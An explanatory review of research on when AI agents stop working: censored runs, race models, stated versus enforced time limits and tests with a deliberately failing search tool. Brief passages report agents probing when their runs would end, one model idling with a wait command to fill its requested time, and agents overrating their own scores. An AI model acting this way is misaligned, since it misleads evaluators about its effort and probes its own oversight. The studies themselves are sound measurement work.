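A complete answer for 13 or more disks doesn't fit within the limit. But most models failed before 9 disks, and a 9-disk answer would use less than a tenth of the limit. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply put the largest possible puzzle at about 7 disks because it assumed that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step of their reasoning. Readers pointed out that they don't, and Lawsen corrected the calculation.

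Lawsen's revised argument was that the models had chosen to stop early. When someone else repeated the experiment, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens. There were too few trials for a reliable estimate, and the test shows only that the models knew the method, not that they could carry it out by hand for hundreds of moves.

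Lawsen also found that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the crossing is impossible, yet the models scored zero for failing to do it.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also reported that the models made their first mistake around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks, and within the first 100 of roughly 1,000 moves with about 10 disks. The models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. A length limit can't explain a wrong move so early in an answer.

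Another possible explanation is bad luck over a long answer. Lawsen calculated that a model with a 99.99% chance of getting each token right has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. To test whether random word choices caused the failures, Shojaee and colleagues turned off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1's output. The model then failed every time at 8 disks, where it had succeeded 18% of the time, so randomness was helping it slightly.

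Later tests also suggest that answer length wasn't the main problem. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around 8 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle, and no answer reached the limit. But when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini solved some with 100 pairs.

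Output limits and impossible puzzles therefore explain some of the original failures, but not the Tower of Hanoi failures at 8 to 10 disks. Early mistakes don't show whether the models gave up, because they explain why the answers were wrong but not why the reasoning got shorter.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found another reason to be careful with token counts. Total token use fell at 8 disks and above, but their test ended each run at the first illegal move, so a model that made an early mistake had little chance to use tokens, regardless of its effort. Tokens per request are a better measure because they don't depend on when the mistake comes. These also fell once the puzzles became too hard, which the researchers interpret as the model recognising that it couldn't succeed. When two models took turns, however, token use stayed high, and the pair often moved disks back and forth indefinitely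 without breaking a rule.

The dispute would have been easier to settle if the original paper had reported, for each answer, whether it hit the length limit, whether the model had shortened the list, where the first mistake came, and whether the puzzle had a solution.

### Why cut-off runs distort averages

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks with a limit of 60 minutes for each. It ends six runs itself, after 12, 18, 25, 33, 41 and 51 minutes, and the harness cuts off the other four at 60. How long would the agent work on average without the limit?

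The six runs that the agent ended average 30 minutes. That underestimates how long the agent takes to stop on its own, because it leaves out the four longest runs, which were cut off at 60 minutes. Counting those as 60 minutes each raises the average to 42 minutes, which is still too low because they would have continued. Statisticians call these four runs censored, meaning that we know only the minimum time they would have taken.

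The median is easier to find than the average. The fifth and sixth shortest runs lasted 41 and 51 minutes, so the median is 46 minutes, however long the four cut-off runs would have lasted. To estimate the average, we have to assume something about what would have happened after the limit. If the agent is equally likely to stop at any moment, we can divide the total working time by the number of runs it ended itself, which gives 420/6 = 70 minutes.

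We can check this assumption by calculating the hazard, the probability that a run ends in a given period if it has lasted until then.

| Period | Runs still going at the start | Runs the agent ended | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 minutes | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 20 to 40 minutes | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 40 to 60 minutes | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| After 60 minutes | 4 | unknown | unknown |

The chance that a run still going will end in the next 20 minutes seems to rise over time, though six endings are too few to be sure. If that chance stayed at 33% after the limit, the average run would last about 62 minutes instead of 70.

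Hazards also let analysts combine runs with different limits. A run the harness cuts off at 20 minutes counts in the first row and then drops out of the table. This works only if the cut-off runs would otherwise have continued like the rest. If an operator stops runs that look stuck, the remaining runs are no longer typical.

An observer can also compare an agent's chance of stopping at each step before and after an event. If the chance is 5% before the agent's tests pass and 60% afterwards, the test result probably affects its decision to stop. If the chance doesn't change, the result probably has no effect.

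### Two causes in a race

An agent may have more than one condition for stopping, and the run ends when the first is met. For example, an agent might stop after using 300,000 tokens in total, or 20,000 tokens after it first sees its program succeed.

| Task | First success | Run ends | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | success |
| Medium | 250,000 tokens | 270,000 tokens | success |
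| Hard | none seen | 300,000 tokens | the agent's own limit |

The agent's limit is always 300,000 tokens, but an observer who averages the three endings would put it at about 223,000 and might think that the agent allows itself less effort on easy tasks. The two successful runs show only that the limit is more than 270,000 tokens. A race model accounts for this by treating a run that ends for one reason as censored for the other.

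### When nobody states a budget

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, used a race model to study when coding agents stop on their own. In their test, Gauntlet, an agent gets a description of a game, a way to interact with it and an empty file. It has to write a program that plays the game without help from a language model. The games include StarCraft II, Civilization and an unpublished dungeon game. The agent decides how to test its program and when the program is finished. The instructions mention no budget or deadline, although some sessions had a time limit the agents didn't know about.

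The researchers saved every version of each program and later tested many of them on maps and starting positions that the agent hadn't seen. They also recorded how 1,110 sessions in 19 games ended, separating those the agent ended from those stopped by a time limit, a usage quota or an operator.

Huang and Xiao counted an agent as having evidence of success once one of its own tests showed that it had solved the task. In the dungeon game, this meant winning at least 95% of a batch of games, and in StarCraft II it meant winning full games in a row. In 91% of the dungeon-game sessions, the agent never had such evidence.

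Sessions without evidence of success tended to end after a model-specific amount of text, from 102,000 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 1.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count newly processed input over the whole session, which can include the same text more than once. For six of the seven models tested on several games, the typical amount varied by no more than 15% between games. But even for the same model and game, the longest sessions were often two or three times as long as the shortest.

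This pattern resembles that of a searcher that stops at its own time limit, except that the limit is an amount of text. Huang and Xiao call this amount an "effective transcript budget". They present it as a way to predict when sessions end and do not claim to have found such a mechanism inside the models.

Sessions with evidence of success ended sooner, after some further polishing. The researchers therefore tested a race model, in which a session ends when the agent has seen success and finished polishing or when it has used its usual amount of text, whichever comes first. For 7 of 10 AI models, the race model predicted new endings better than the text budget alone. One of the other three couldn't be evaluated.

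GPT-6 Astra was an exception. It ended 14 sessions itself, all after evidence of success, and never stopped after a failed test. It may have a text budget too, but it always succeeded before reaching one, so the data can't show how large that budget is.

An agent's evidence of success can still be misleading. Of 91 dungeon-game sessions that agents ended themselves, 65 finished with a test that used only starting positions the agent had already tried. In a separate experiment, Huang and Xiao paused sessions and continued each one in two copies, one with the old test positions and one with new ones. For Claude Fable 5, the new positions improved the final program in all nine pairs that finished, by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Three other pairs didn't finish. The new positions had no clear benefit for two other models.

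An agent could also stop after a certain amount of text because its memory is full. When a session's text grows too long, the harness replaces part of it with a summary. But only 38 of the 330 plotted endings came after such a summary, so most agents stopped before their memory filled up. When GPT-5.6 Sol played Civilization, the harness summarized text dozens of times and some sessions lasted up to 16 times the model's usual budget, so the budget is a poor guide to very long sessions.

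The study has other limits:

- Huang and Xiao devised the race model after seeing the data. They had registered a hazard analysis in advance, and it gave a similar result.
- Each combination of model, game and condition had between 1 and 10 sessions, so a few unusual sessions could affect the results.
- The Claude and GPT models used different harnesses, which may explain part of the difference between them.
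- Most of the models' reasoning was hidden, so the researchers could observe what agents did but not why.

When estimating the text budgets, the researchers also left out sessions that were cut off. As with the ten runs above, this could make some budgets look too small. The hazard analysis avoids the problem by treating those sessions as censored. In one of the sessions that were cut off, GPT-5.6 Sol worked on an easy version of Civilization for about 190 hours and made 50,000 tool calls before someone stopped it. Its final program lost all 16 test games, while two other sessions with the same model and conditions won 12 and 16.

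### Timeouts and unused budgets

Agents in other tests seem to have the opposite problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, gave 17 models 46 long tasks, such as repairing scientific software, with a limit of 90 minutes. They sorted 660 unsuccessful runs by how they ended:

| Ending | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Time ran out while the agent was working | 518 | 79% |
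| The agent stopped | 124 | 19% |
| The harness failed | 18 | 3% |

The benchmark had 782 runs in total and only 50 passed, so this breakdown seems to leave out 72 unsuccessful runs.

The average run lasted 88.9 minutes, but so many runs were cut off that this is a poor measure of how long the tasks take. The average also includes one model, Hy3, whose runs averaged 176 minutes, so the limit enforced for Hy3 must have been longer than 90 minutes in at least some runs. Without Hy3, the average is 83 minutes.

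Many of the runs that timed out might have failed even with more time. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average score was between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. But a low score doesn't prove that an agent was far from finishing, because it can earn its last points quickly after long preparation.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, one question per run. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate funds for experiments. The agents could check their spending and the time whenever they wanted, and the logs record frequent checks. Even so, one agent used just over a third of its model budget and the other about 40%. The original papers' authors rejected both results.

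One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after an AI reviewer had rejected its paper again. It can't have believed its work met the standard it had been given. It may have thought further work wouldn't help, or failed to realize how much it could do in seven hours. Kirgis and colleagues favor the second explanation, noting that an agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

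The two sets of results are less different than they look, because the research agents had money left but little time. One submitted its final draft with two hours of its six days left and 59% of its model budget unspent. At that rate, it would have needed about two weeks to spend the full $3,000. The amount left over therefore depends on how slowly the agent spent money as well as on when it decided to stop. The agent could have spent faster by running more work in parallel, so the slow pace was at least partly its choice.

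The time limits also differed greatly. An agent that normally gives up after five hours without a sign of success would hit a 90-minute limit on every hard task but stop long before a six-day deadline. The same stopping rule could then produce timeouts in one test and unused time in the other. This can't be the whole explanation, because the research agents kept working until close to their deadline and may have been pacing themselves by it.

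The type of task probably matters too. An agent repairing software can usually find another error to fix. The research agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, then mostly added checks and caveats to weak results. They may have had plenty of budget left but no good idea of how to use it.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. But this run used a different harness. Whenever the agent stopped with budget remaining, the harness had another model review the paper and then sent the agent back to work, so the run would have continued until a budget ran out, whatever stopping rule the agent followed. To find out when GPT-5.6 Sol would have stopped on its own, an observer would need a log of its first attempt to finish and every restart that followed.

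## Testing an agent by changing its time limit

The research agents that had six days to write a paper worked until close to their deadline. An experimenter can't tell from their logs how long they would have worked with a limit of three or twelve days, and would have to change the limit to find out.

An agent has a stated time limit, which is in its instructions, and an enforced limit, when the harness ends the run. The two are usually the same, so if a longer limit leads to longer runs, the agent may have responded to its instructions, or the harness may have stopped cutting it off. An experimenter can tell which by varying the two limits separately.

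The table shows how long five agents would work on the same task with limits of 4 and 8 hours.

| Stopping rule | Stated 4, enforced 4 | Stated 4, enforced 8 | Stated 8, enforced 4 | Stated 8, enforced 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a fixed standard, which it meets after 3 hours | 3 h | 3 h | 3 h | 3 h |
| Works until the harness ends the run | 4 h | 8 h | 4 h | 8 h |
| Works right up to the stated limit | 4 h | 4 h | 4 h, cut off | 8 h |
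| Stops after 40% of the stated limit | 1.6 h | 1.6 h | 3.2 h | 3.2 h |
| Sets a higher standard when the stated limit is longer | 2 h | 2 h | 3 h | 3 h |

The last two agents both respond only to the stated limit, so telling them apart takes a further experiment.

The design works only if the agent can't discover the enforced limit. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) mentions an investigation of agents that used an outside signal to probe when their runs would end. The agents are believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs. An agent still running after its stated limit also learns that the limit wasn't real.

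Some systems already separate the two limits. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory token budget for a whole run. Claude sees a countdown and uses it to pace its work, but may exceed the budget. A separate setting cuts off any single reply that gets too long. To enforce a limit on the whole run, the experimenter has to count tokens in the harness. Anthropic warns that if the stated budget is clearly too small, Claude may refuse the task, reduce its scope or stop early.

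*Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), from the software company Cognition, reports that the model took shortcuts when it estimated that its context window (the text it can take in at once) was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition's engineers raised the stated limit to 1 million tokens but capped actual use at 200,000, and the model stopped rushing. They give no figures for this comparison.

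### Stating a very small budget

Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) used a simpler version of the design in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* They varied whether the instructions stated a budget and whether the harness enforced it. A small open model, Qwen3-coder-30B, repaired 136 short programs four times under each condition. The budget was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Runs without an enforced budget had a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens.

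| Instructions | Repaired, budget not enforced | Repaired, budget enforced |
|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 73.5% | 53.5% |
| State the budget | 76.5% | 57.9% |
| Add a neutral sentence | not tested | 60.7% |

Enforcing the budget lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. The agent recovered 4.4 of those points when it was told the budget, but it recovered at least as many when it was instead given a neutral sentence saying the task was part of a batch. Without that control, the experimenters would have credited the improvement to knowing the budget. A test of a stated limit should therefore include a control group that gets an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

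A model that can make only two attempts has little to plan, so these results may not carry over to agents that work for hours. How the experimenter presents the limit can also matter. Negotiating agents in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) adapted unreliably to a deadline stated once, and often did much better when they saw the remaining time at every turn. Nabi and colleagues also tried a countdown, but it did no better than a neutral message.

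### Six models at eight time limits

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft and making a database faster. The full time limits ran from 4 to 18 hours. A score of 0 usually means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable result. The tasks have no pass mark, and hidden cases determine the score, so the agent has to decide when to stop.

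The researchers ran six models at eight limits, from 1/128 of each task's full time upward. They changed the stated and enforced limits together. The table gives average scores at five of the limits, with the share of the time used in brackets.

| Model | 1/128 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/2 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 (88%) | 9.0 (83%) | 22.1 (85%) | 43.5 (87%) | 54.6 (86%) |
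| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 (106%) | 14.7 (101%) | 27.6 (100%) | 38.6 (98%) | 44.2 (95%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 (60%) | 4.9 (64%) | 14.4 (70%) | 31.6 (75%) | 41.6 (75%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 (106%) | 14.7 (101%) | 26.6 (100%) | 37.2 (98%) | 41.2 (95%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 (103%) | 2.4 (94%) | 5.0 (86%) | 9.2 (80%) | 11.8 (74%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 (92%) | 3.3 (89%) | 6.6 (74%) | 9.6 (60%) | 12.4 (56%) |

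Some shares exceed 100% because the harness checked the time only between turns.

The two GPT models used nearly all of every limit. At the shortest limit, the harness cut off 90% of Astra's runs. At half the full time, it cut off 14%, although Astra still used 98% of the time allowed. Most runs at that limit would count as voluntary endings in a log, even though the agent had worked almost to the deadline.

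Across all eight limits, Fable 5.2 used 82% to 88% of its time and Opus 5.5 used 60% to 75%. On a task with a full limit of eight hours, Opus would therefore work for about 2 minutes at the shortest limit and 6 hours at the longest. The harness almost never cut Opus off, so the enforced limit can't explain why its working time varied so much. A fixed standard can't either, because an agent that meets its standard in 2 minutes has no reason to continue for 6 hours.

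### Eight hours instead of four

A longer test of Opus 5.5 shows the effect of the stated limit more directly. Cole and colleagues gave it different limits for two tasks, aircraft design and storm-surge forecasting, and kept everything else the same. They ran it 48 times at each limit, except for the four-hour aircraft limit, which had 96 runs. GLM-5.3 did 24 aircraft runs at each of two limits.

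| Task and model | Limit | Average time worked | Score on the task's own scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, Opus 5.5 | 4 h | 1.2 h | 0.43 |
| Aircraft, Opus 5.5 | 8 h | 2.5 h | 0.55 |
| Aircraft, Opus 5.5 | 16 h | 8.9 h | 0.62 |
| Storm surge, Opus 5.5 | 4 h | 2.3 h | 0.47 |
| Storm surge, Opus 5.5 | 8 h | 3.4 h | 0.54 |
| Aircraft, GLM-5.3 | 8 h | 1.6 h | 0.15 |
| Aircraft, GLM-5.3 | 16 h | 1.6 h | 0.15 |

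On the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100, Opus scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design with an eight-hour limit than with a four-hour limit (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 20.7). On storm-surge forecasting, it scored 7.1 points higher (3.6 to 10.5). No run reached its limit, and most runs with the eight-hour limit finished within four hours (38 of 48 on aircraft design and 40 of 48 on storm-surge forecasting).

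If Opus had stopped once its work met a fixed standard, the longer limit would have made no difference, because the shorter one never interrupted it. If it had worked until its time ran out, the four-hour runs would have lasted four hours. Opus instead behaved like one of the last two agents in the table of predictions.

The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a stated limit of eight hours and an enforced limit of four. The harness would have cut off ten aircraft runs and eight storm-surge runs, and some of the improvement may come from what those runs did after the fourth hour. With a stated limit of four hours, raising the enforced limit to eight would change nothing, because no run with that stated limit lasted four hours.

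Work after the fourth hour is unlikely to account for the whole increase in average scores. To raise the average of 48 aircraft runs by 14.3 points, the ten long runs would each have had to gain about 69 points after the fourth hour. The eight long storm-surge runs would each have had to gain about 43. The researchers could check this without new runs by grading the last version each agent submitted before the four-hour mark.

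### Pacing or a higher standard

Opus may pace its work to fit the time limit, or it may take the limit as a sign of how good the result should be, since a client who allows eight hours presumably expects better work than one who allows four.

The logs mostly support the pacing explanation. On four other tasks, Opus looked up its deadline in its first or second step and stopped when it judged that too little time remained for another change and a full check. When the limit was halved, the number of minutes it left unused fell by only 33% to 40%.

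The aircraft task also gave agents a budget of twelve test flights, and Opus used all of them in every four-hour and eight-hour run. It typically submitted its design 15 to 20 minutes after the last flight, often with hours left, because it couldn't test any more changes. Longer time limits made Opus use its flights more slowly. The last flight came after a median of 51 minutes with a four-hour limit and 79 minutes with an eight-hour limit. With sixteen hours, Opus spaced its flights about four times as far apart as with eight. GLM-5.3 flew at the same pace under both of its time limits and stopped about 16 minutes after the last flight, so the flight budget probably determined when it stopped.

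One result fits less well with the idea that an agent squeezes the same plan into less time. On two other tasks, designing concrete buildings and arranging a program's code in memory, runs with half the time ended with about the same score as full-length runs had at their halfway point. If the agents had squeezed in the whole plan, they should have been further along by then. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and it combines runs by Opus with runs by GPT-6.1 Sol, which works almost until the time limit.

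Studies of people support both explanations. In *Timeless Demonstrations of Parkinson's First Law* (1999), students expected to judge four sets of photographs. Those who learned before the third set that the fourth was cancelled spent longer on the third, although it was no harder, which resembles pacing. Medical Xpress (2018) reports experiments in which distant deadlines made people think tasks such as planning a party were harder and commit more time and money to them. They apparently took the deadline as information about the task. The effect was weaker when the task was familiar or had a clear solution.

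Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found a similar difference between tasks in AI agents. They gave three models 222 tasks and asked them to work for the full time requested, trying three lengths per task under the same hidden cut-off. When asked to work 16 times longer, GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times longer, GPT-5.6 Sol 5 times and Claude Fable 5.1 only 1.9 times. But on open-ended tasks, Fable 5.1's results correspond to working about 8 times longer for the same increase, compared with 1.6 times on the other tasks. On one programming problem, it worked for 3.6 minutes when asked to work for 10, 12 minutes when asked for 40, and 61 minutes when asked for 150.

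Fable 5.1 therefore seems to stop when a task is finished if the task has a clear end, and otherwise to rely on the stated time. None of the tasks in *OWE-Bench* has a pass mark, which may be why the time limit affected Opus so much. However, the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because a request to work for a certain time is a stronger instruction than a limit.

To separate pacing from a higher standard, an experimenter could change what the limit implies about quality, or how much work fits into it.

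| Experiment | If the agent paces itself | If the limit sets its standard |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that the limit was drawn at random and that the same quality is needed in every run | still works longer when the limit is longer | works equally long under both limits |
| Keep the limit the same but make the tools run twice as fast | works about as long and gets more done | reaches its standard sooner and stops sooner |

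The second experiment doesn't depend on the agent believing an explanation. On the aircraft task, it would also need a larger supply of test flights, because an agent that runs out of flights may stop early under either rule. An agent could also partly follow both rules, which would make each effect smaller than the prediction in the table.

### How agents judged their own work

Stopping after a set time has an advantage for an agent that can't tell how good its work is. Cole and colleagues had each of 14 models read the log of its own finished run and predict its score on the hidden cases. All 14 overestimated their scores, by 21 points on average. An agent that overestimated by that much and stopped when it believed its score was 70 would have a score of 49.

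The agents could test their work on practice cases, where it scored 18 points higher than on the hidden cases. They expected a difference of only 5.5 points, but they made this prediction after the run, so it doesn't show exactly what an agent believed when it stopped. Estimates that agents wrote down while working were also too high, by 25 points.

Agents were much better at comparing their own versions. On tasks where the researchers graded every submitted version, the version an agent chose as final scored on average less than 2 points below its best. An agent can therefore correctly judge that its latest design is an improvement but misjudge whether it is good enough.

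The researchers gave new runs finished work on two tasks and one more hour to improve it. Agents told to validate every change returned the work unchanged in 18% of runs, compared with 3% without that instruction, but the average score stayed the same. The agents were still checking against the same practice cases.

### One long run or two short ones

Because agents can often tell which of two results is better, a user with eight hours might prefer two four-hour runs to one eight-hour run. Cole and colleagues compared these options on five tasks with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, repeating the comparison 48 times for each model on each task. From each pair of short runs, they kept the one with the better score on the practice cases.

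| Option | Average score compared with one full-length run |
|---|---|
| One half-length run | 9.7 points lower |
| The better of two half-length runs on the practice cases | 5.7 points lower |
| The better of two half-length runs on the hidden cases | 3.4 points lower |

Even with perfect hindsight about which attempt was better, a second attempt didn't make up for the shorter runs. The loss was largest, at about 13 points, on the task of training a language model to handle longer texts. Two short runs practically tied with one long run on two tasks, filling gaps in satellite images and arranging code in memory, and didn't clearly beat it on any.

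A shorter limit mostly gives Sol less time to work, while Opus also stops earlier within a limit it wouldn't have reached anyway. The experiment doesn't show how two Opus runs would have done if each had been told it had eight hours but was cut off after four. This might keep much of the benefit of the longer limit, but it would risk cutting off some runs before they submit their best work.

### Reporting the limit with the score

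A stated limit is part of the test conditions, even if no run reaches it. Doubling the limit as a precaution may change how Opus behaves. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, search agents answered later when their stated budget doubled.

The time limit can also change which model scores higher. In *OWE-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at one eighth of the full time limit, but Fable 5.2 leads by 10.4 points at the full limit. A score reported without its time limit therefore can't show which model is better for a user who has one hour rather than eight.

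Testers should report each score with the stated limit, the enforced limit, the average time used and the share of runs that the harness cut off. They should also report whether the agent saw a countdown and list any other budget, such as the twelve test flights. If the score is meant to describe the agent in general, they should repeat some runs with a different stated limit and publish both results.

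An agent that uses all its time may not be doing useful work throughout, though. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the logs of 49 runs on practical tasks that GPT-6 Astra ended almost exactly at the requested time. In 11 runs, it was still changing the result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished and then ran a command that made it wait until the time was up.

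## Testing an agent by changing what it finds

Changing the time limit shows whether an agent adjusts its pace to the time available. To find out whether its results make it stop, an experimenter has to change the results while keeping the time limit fixed.

We can't answer this question from success rates, just as we couldn't distinguish the two hotel agents by the price of the final room. If a search tool has broken, an agent that gives up after five useless results can get the same share of questions right as one that keeps searching until its last action, because both end up answering from memory.

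### A search tool that fails on purpose

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, by Chubin Zhang and colleagues, reports an experiment with a tool like this. Seven agents answered questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question had its own collection of ten paragraphs, including those two. The agents could search the collection, look up a keyword in an article, or answer, and could take up to eight actions in all. To make a search fail, the researchers returned a paragraph from another question's collection.

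The main test used 300 questions, each in six versions:

- The tool works throughout.
- The tool fails throughout.
- The tool fails for the first one, two or three results and then recovers (three versions).
- The tool works for two results and fails from the third on.

An agent does badly if it gives up at the first failure of a tool that later recovers, or if it runs out of actions retrying a tool that stays broken.

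The researchers recorded how the agents judged each result separately from what they did next. They copied the conversation, asked the agent in the copy whether the last result was useful or useless, and discarded the copy. Every model whose judgments they recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Four of five models called a paragraph with the necessary facts useful 77% to 98% of the time when it first appeared. The fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, did so only 57% of the time.

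### Comparing runs at the same step

An agent that answers more often after four or five failures in a row than after one or two may be responding to the time that has passed, not to the failures. If the tool has failed from the start, the two increase together. A simulated agent that always answered on its sixth action, whatever it had found, showed a difference of 50 percentage points in this comparison.

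The time-matched contrast avoids the problem by comparing runs that have reached the same step. It is the chance that the agent answers after judging every result so far useless, minus the chance that it answers after judging the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. Zhang and colleagues calculated this difference after three, four, five and six results and took a weighted average. They left out the last action because it is the agent's final chance to answer.

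The table uses invented counts for two agents. The evidence-driven agent tends to answer after five useless results in a row, while the deadline-driven agent becomes more likely to answer as its actions run out.

| Agent | Results so far | Answered when all were useless | Answered when an earlier one was useful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-driven | 4 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 |
| Evidence-driven | 5 | 90 of 100 | 5 of 50 | +0.80 |
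| Deadline-driven | 4 | 10 of 100 | 5 of 50 | 0 |
| Deadline-driven | 5 | 36 of 90 | 18 of 45 | 0 |

The deadline-driven agent's chance of answering rises equally in both kinds of run, from 10% to 40%, so the contrast is zero. The evidence-driven agent's average contrast is 0.40, well below 0.80, because the average includes a step at which the agent hasn't yet seen five useless results. In the researchers' simulations, an agent that always answered after five useless results in a row had a contrast of 0.38.

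A negative contrast can also be reasonable. If an agent answers in 20 of the 50 runs with an earlier useful result and in none of the others, its contrast is −0.40. The useful result may have contained most of the answer, which would be a good reason to stop searching. A negative value rules out an agent that stops mainly because useless results pile up, but it doesn't show that the agent ignores evidence.

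### Judging a tool useless and still using it

Without extra instructions, all four open models had negative contrasts, from −0.02 to −0.11. To check whether earlier useful results explained this, Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of each further useless result separately. For the three smallest models, each such result lowered the chance of answering at the next action by 1 to 2 percentage points.

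The next table covers questions where the tool failed throughout and the agent judged five results in a row useless. When an agent didn't answer, it nearly always kept searching until it ran out of actions.

| Agent | Questions | Agent then answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |
| Search-R1, trained to search | 165 | 29 |

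Five of the seven agents therefore answered at most 7% of these questions. Search-R1 answered 18%, but it also called 89% of a working tool's results useless, so its judgments are hard to interpret.

The exception was Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers tested on 100 questions. On 65 of them, a separate run with the same broken tool contained five useless judgments in a row. When left alone, Sonnet used up its actions on 29 of those 65. Its contrast was +0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.18), which the researchers calculated from when the tool actually failed because they hadn't saved most of Sonnet's judgments.

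Continuing to search would make sense if the tool were likely to recover, but in this test it rarely helped. The small models would have been right 15% to 17% of the time if they had answered after the fifth useless result, and were right at most 7% of the time when they carried on. Haiku could lose more accuracy by continuing, because it was right on 114 of the 284 questions (40%) when the harness made it answer at that point.

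The agents' forecasts don't explain their persistence either. At 595 points, Llama-3.1-8B reported a better chance of success from answering now than from continuing, but it answered at only 32 of them.

### Telling the agent more

The agents may not have known that their actions were limited, or that they could answer without evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested both explanations by changing the instructions. Each table cell shows the time-matched contrast, followed by the share of correct answers averaged over the six versions.

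| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instructions | −0.11, 19% | −0.02, 26% | −0.06, 45% | −0.07, 51% |
| May answer from memory | −0.16, 21% | −0.19, 27% | −0.32, 42% | +0.01, 52% |
| Budget stated | −0.18, 33% | −0.10, 31% | −0.20, 46% | 0.00, 58% |
| Stopping rule stated | −0.31, 21% | +0.09, 27% | −0.18, 44% | +0.08, 53% |
| Price of a call stated | −0.18, 33% | −0.17, 32% | −0.19, 46% | +0.09, 58% |
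| Running count shown | −0.24, 36% | −0.14, 27% | −0.15, 43% | not tested |
| Stopping rule enforced | +0.33, 24% | +0.37, 33% | +0.33, 47% | +0.33, 57% |

The budget instructions included the limit of eight actions, the number remaining and the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong. They raised success for all four models, but the three smallest still waited for the deadline, giving 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action when the tool failed throughout. Doubling the limit moved their typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Llama-3.1-8B went from 7.0 tool calls per question to 14.4 and answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

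An agent's success can be misleading about how it decides when to stop. Qwen2.5-7B did better with a stated budget than with an enforced stopping rule, although only the enforced rule made its stopping depend on a series of useless results. Without either, it often answered after a single useless result, and the stated budget encouraged it to keep looking.

The stated rule told agents to answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it, and the other two models didn't. Telling agents that each call deducted 0.05 points, and that a correct answer earned 1 point, changed little for the small models. Even showing agents a running count of the results they had judged useless didn't make them use it to decide when to stop.

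Claude Haiku 4.5 responded more strongly to the price. Its success rate on 200 questions rose from 52% to 66%, compared with 61% under the enforced rule. Its contrast was close to zero, so it seems to have learned to answer in time rather than to respond to the failures. The comparison somewhat favors the stated price, because the researchers had by then fixed a formatting problem that spoiled some earlier runs.

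More reasoning didn't solve the problem. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of the questions on which the tool failed throughout, up from 11%. But when the tool recovered after two failures, the model answered 47% of the questions before the tool returned any real result.

### Making the agent stop

Under the enforced rule, the harness removes the search actions after five judgments of "useless" in a row, so the agent can only answer. A positive contrast is therefore expected and doesn't show that the agent decided to stop. The useful test is whether the rule improves the results, and it did for all four open models and Haiku, by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points. When the tool failed throughout, Haiku went from no correct answers to 38%. Doubling the limit didn't change when agents answered.

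Part of the gain comes just from getting an answer before the actions run out. The researchers showed this by replacing the agents' judgments with random ones, keeping the share of "useless" judgments the same. The random judgments produced about three quarters of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B but only about a fifth for Qwen3-8B. A simple program that labeled a result useless when it shared few words with the question worked about as well as the models' own judgments.

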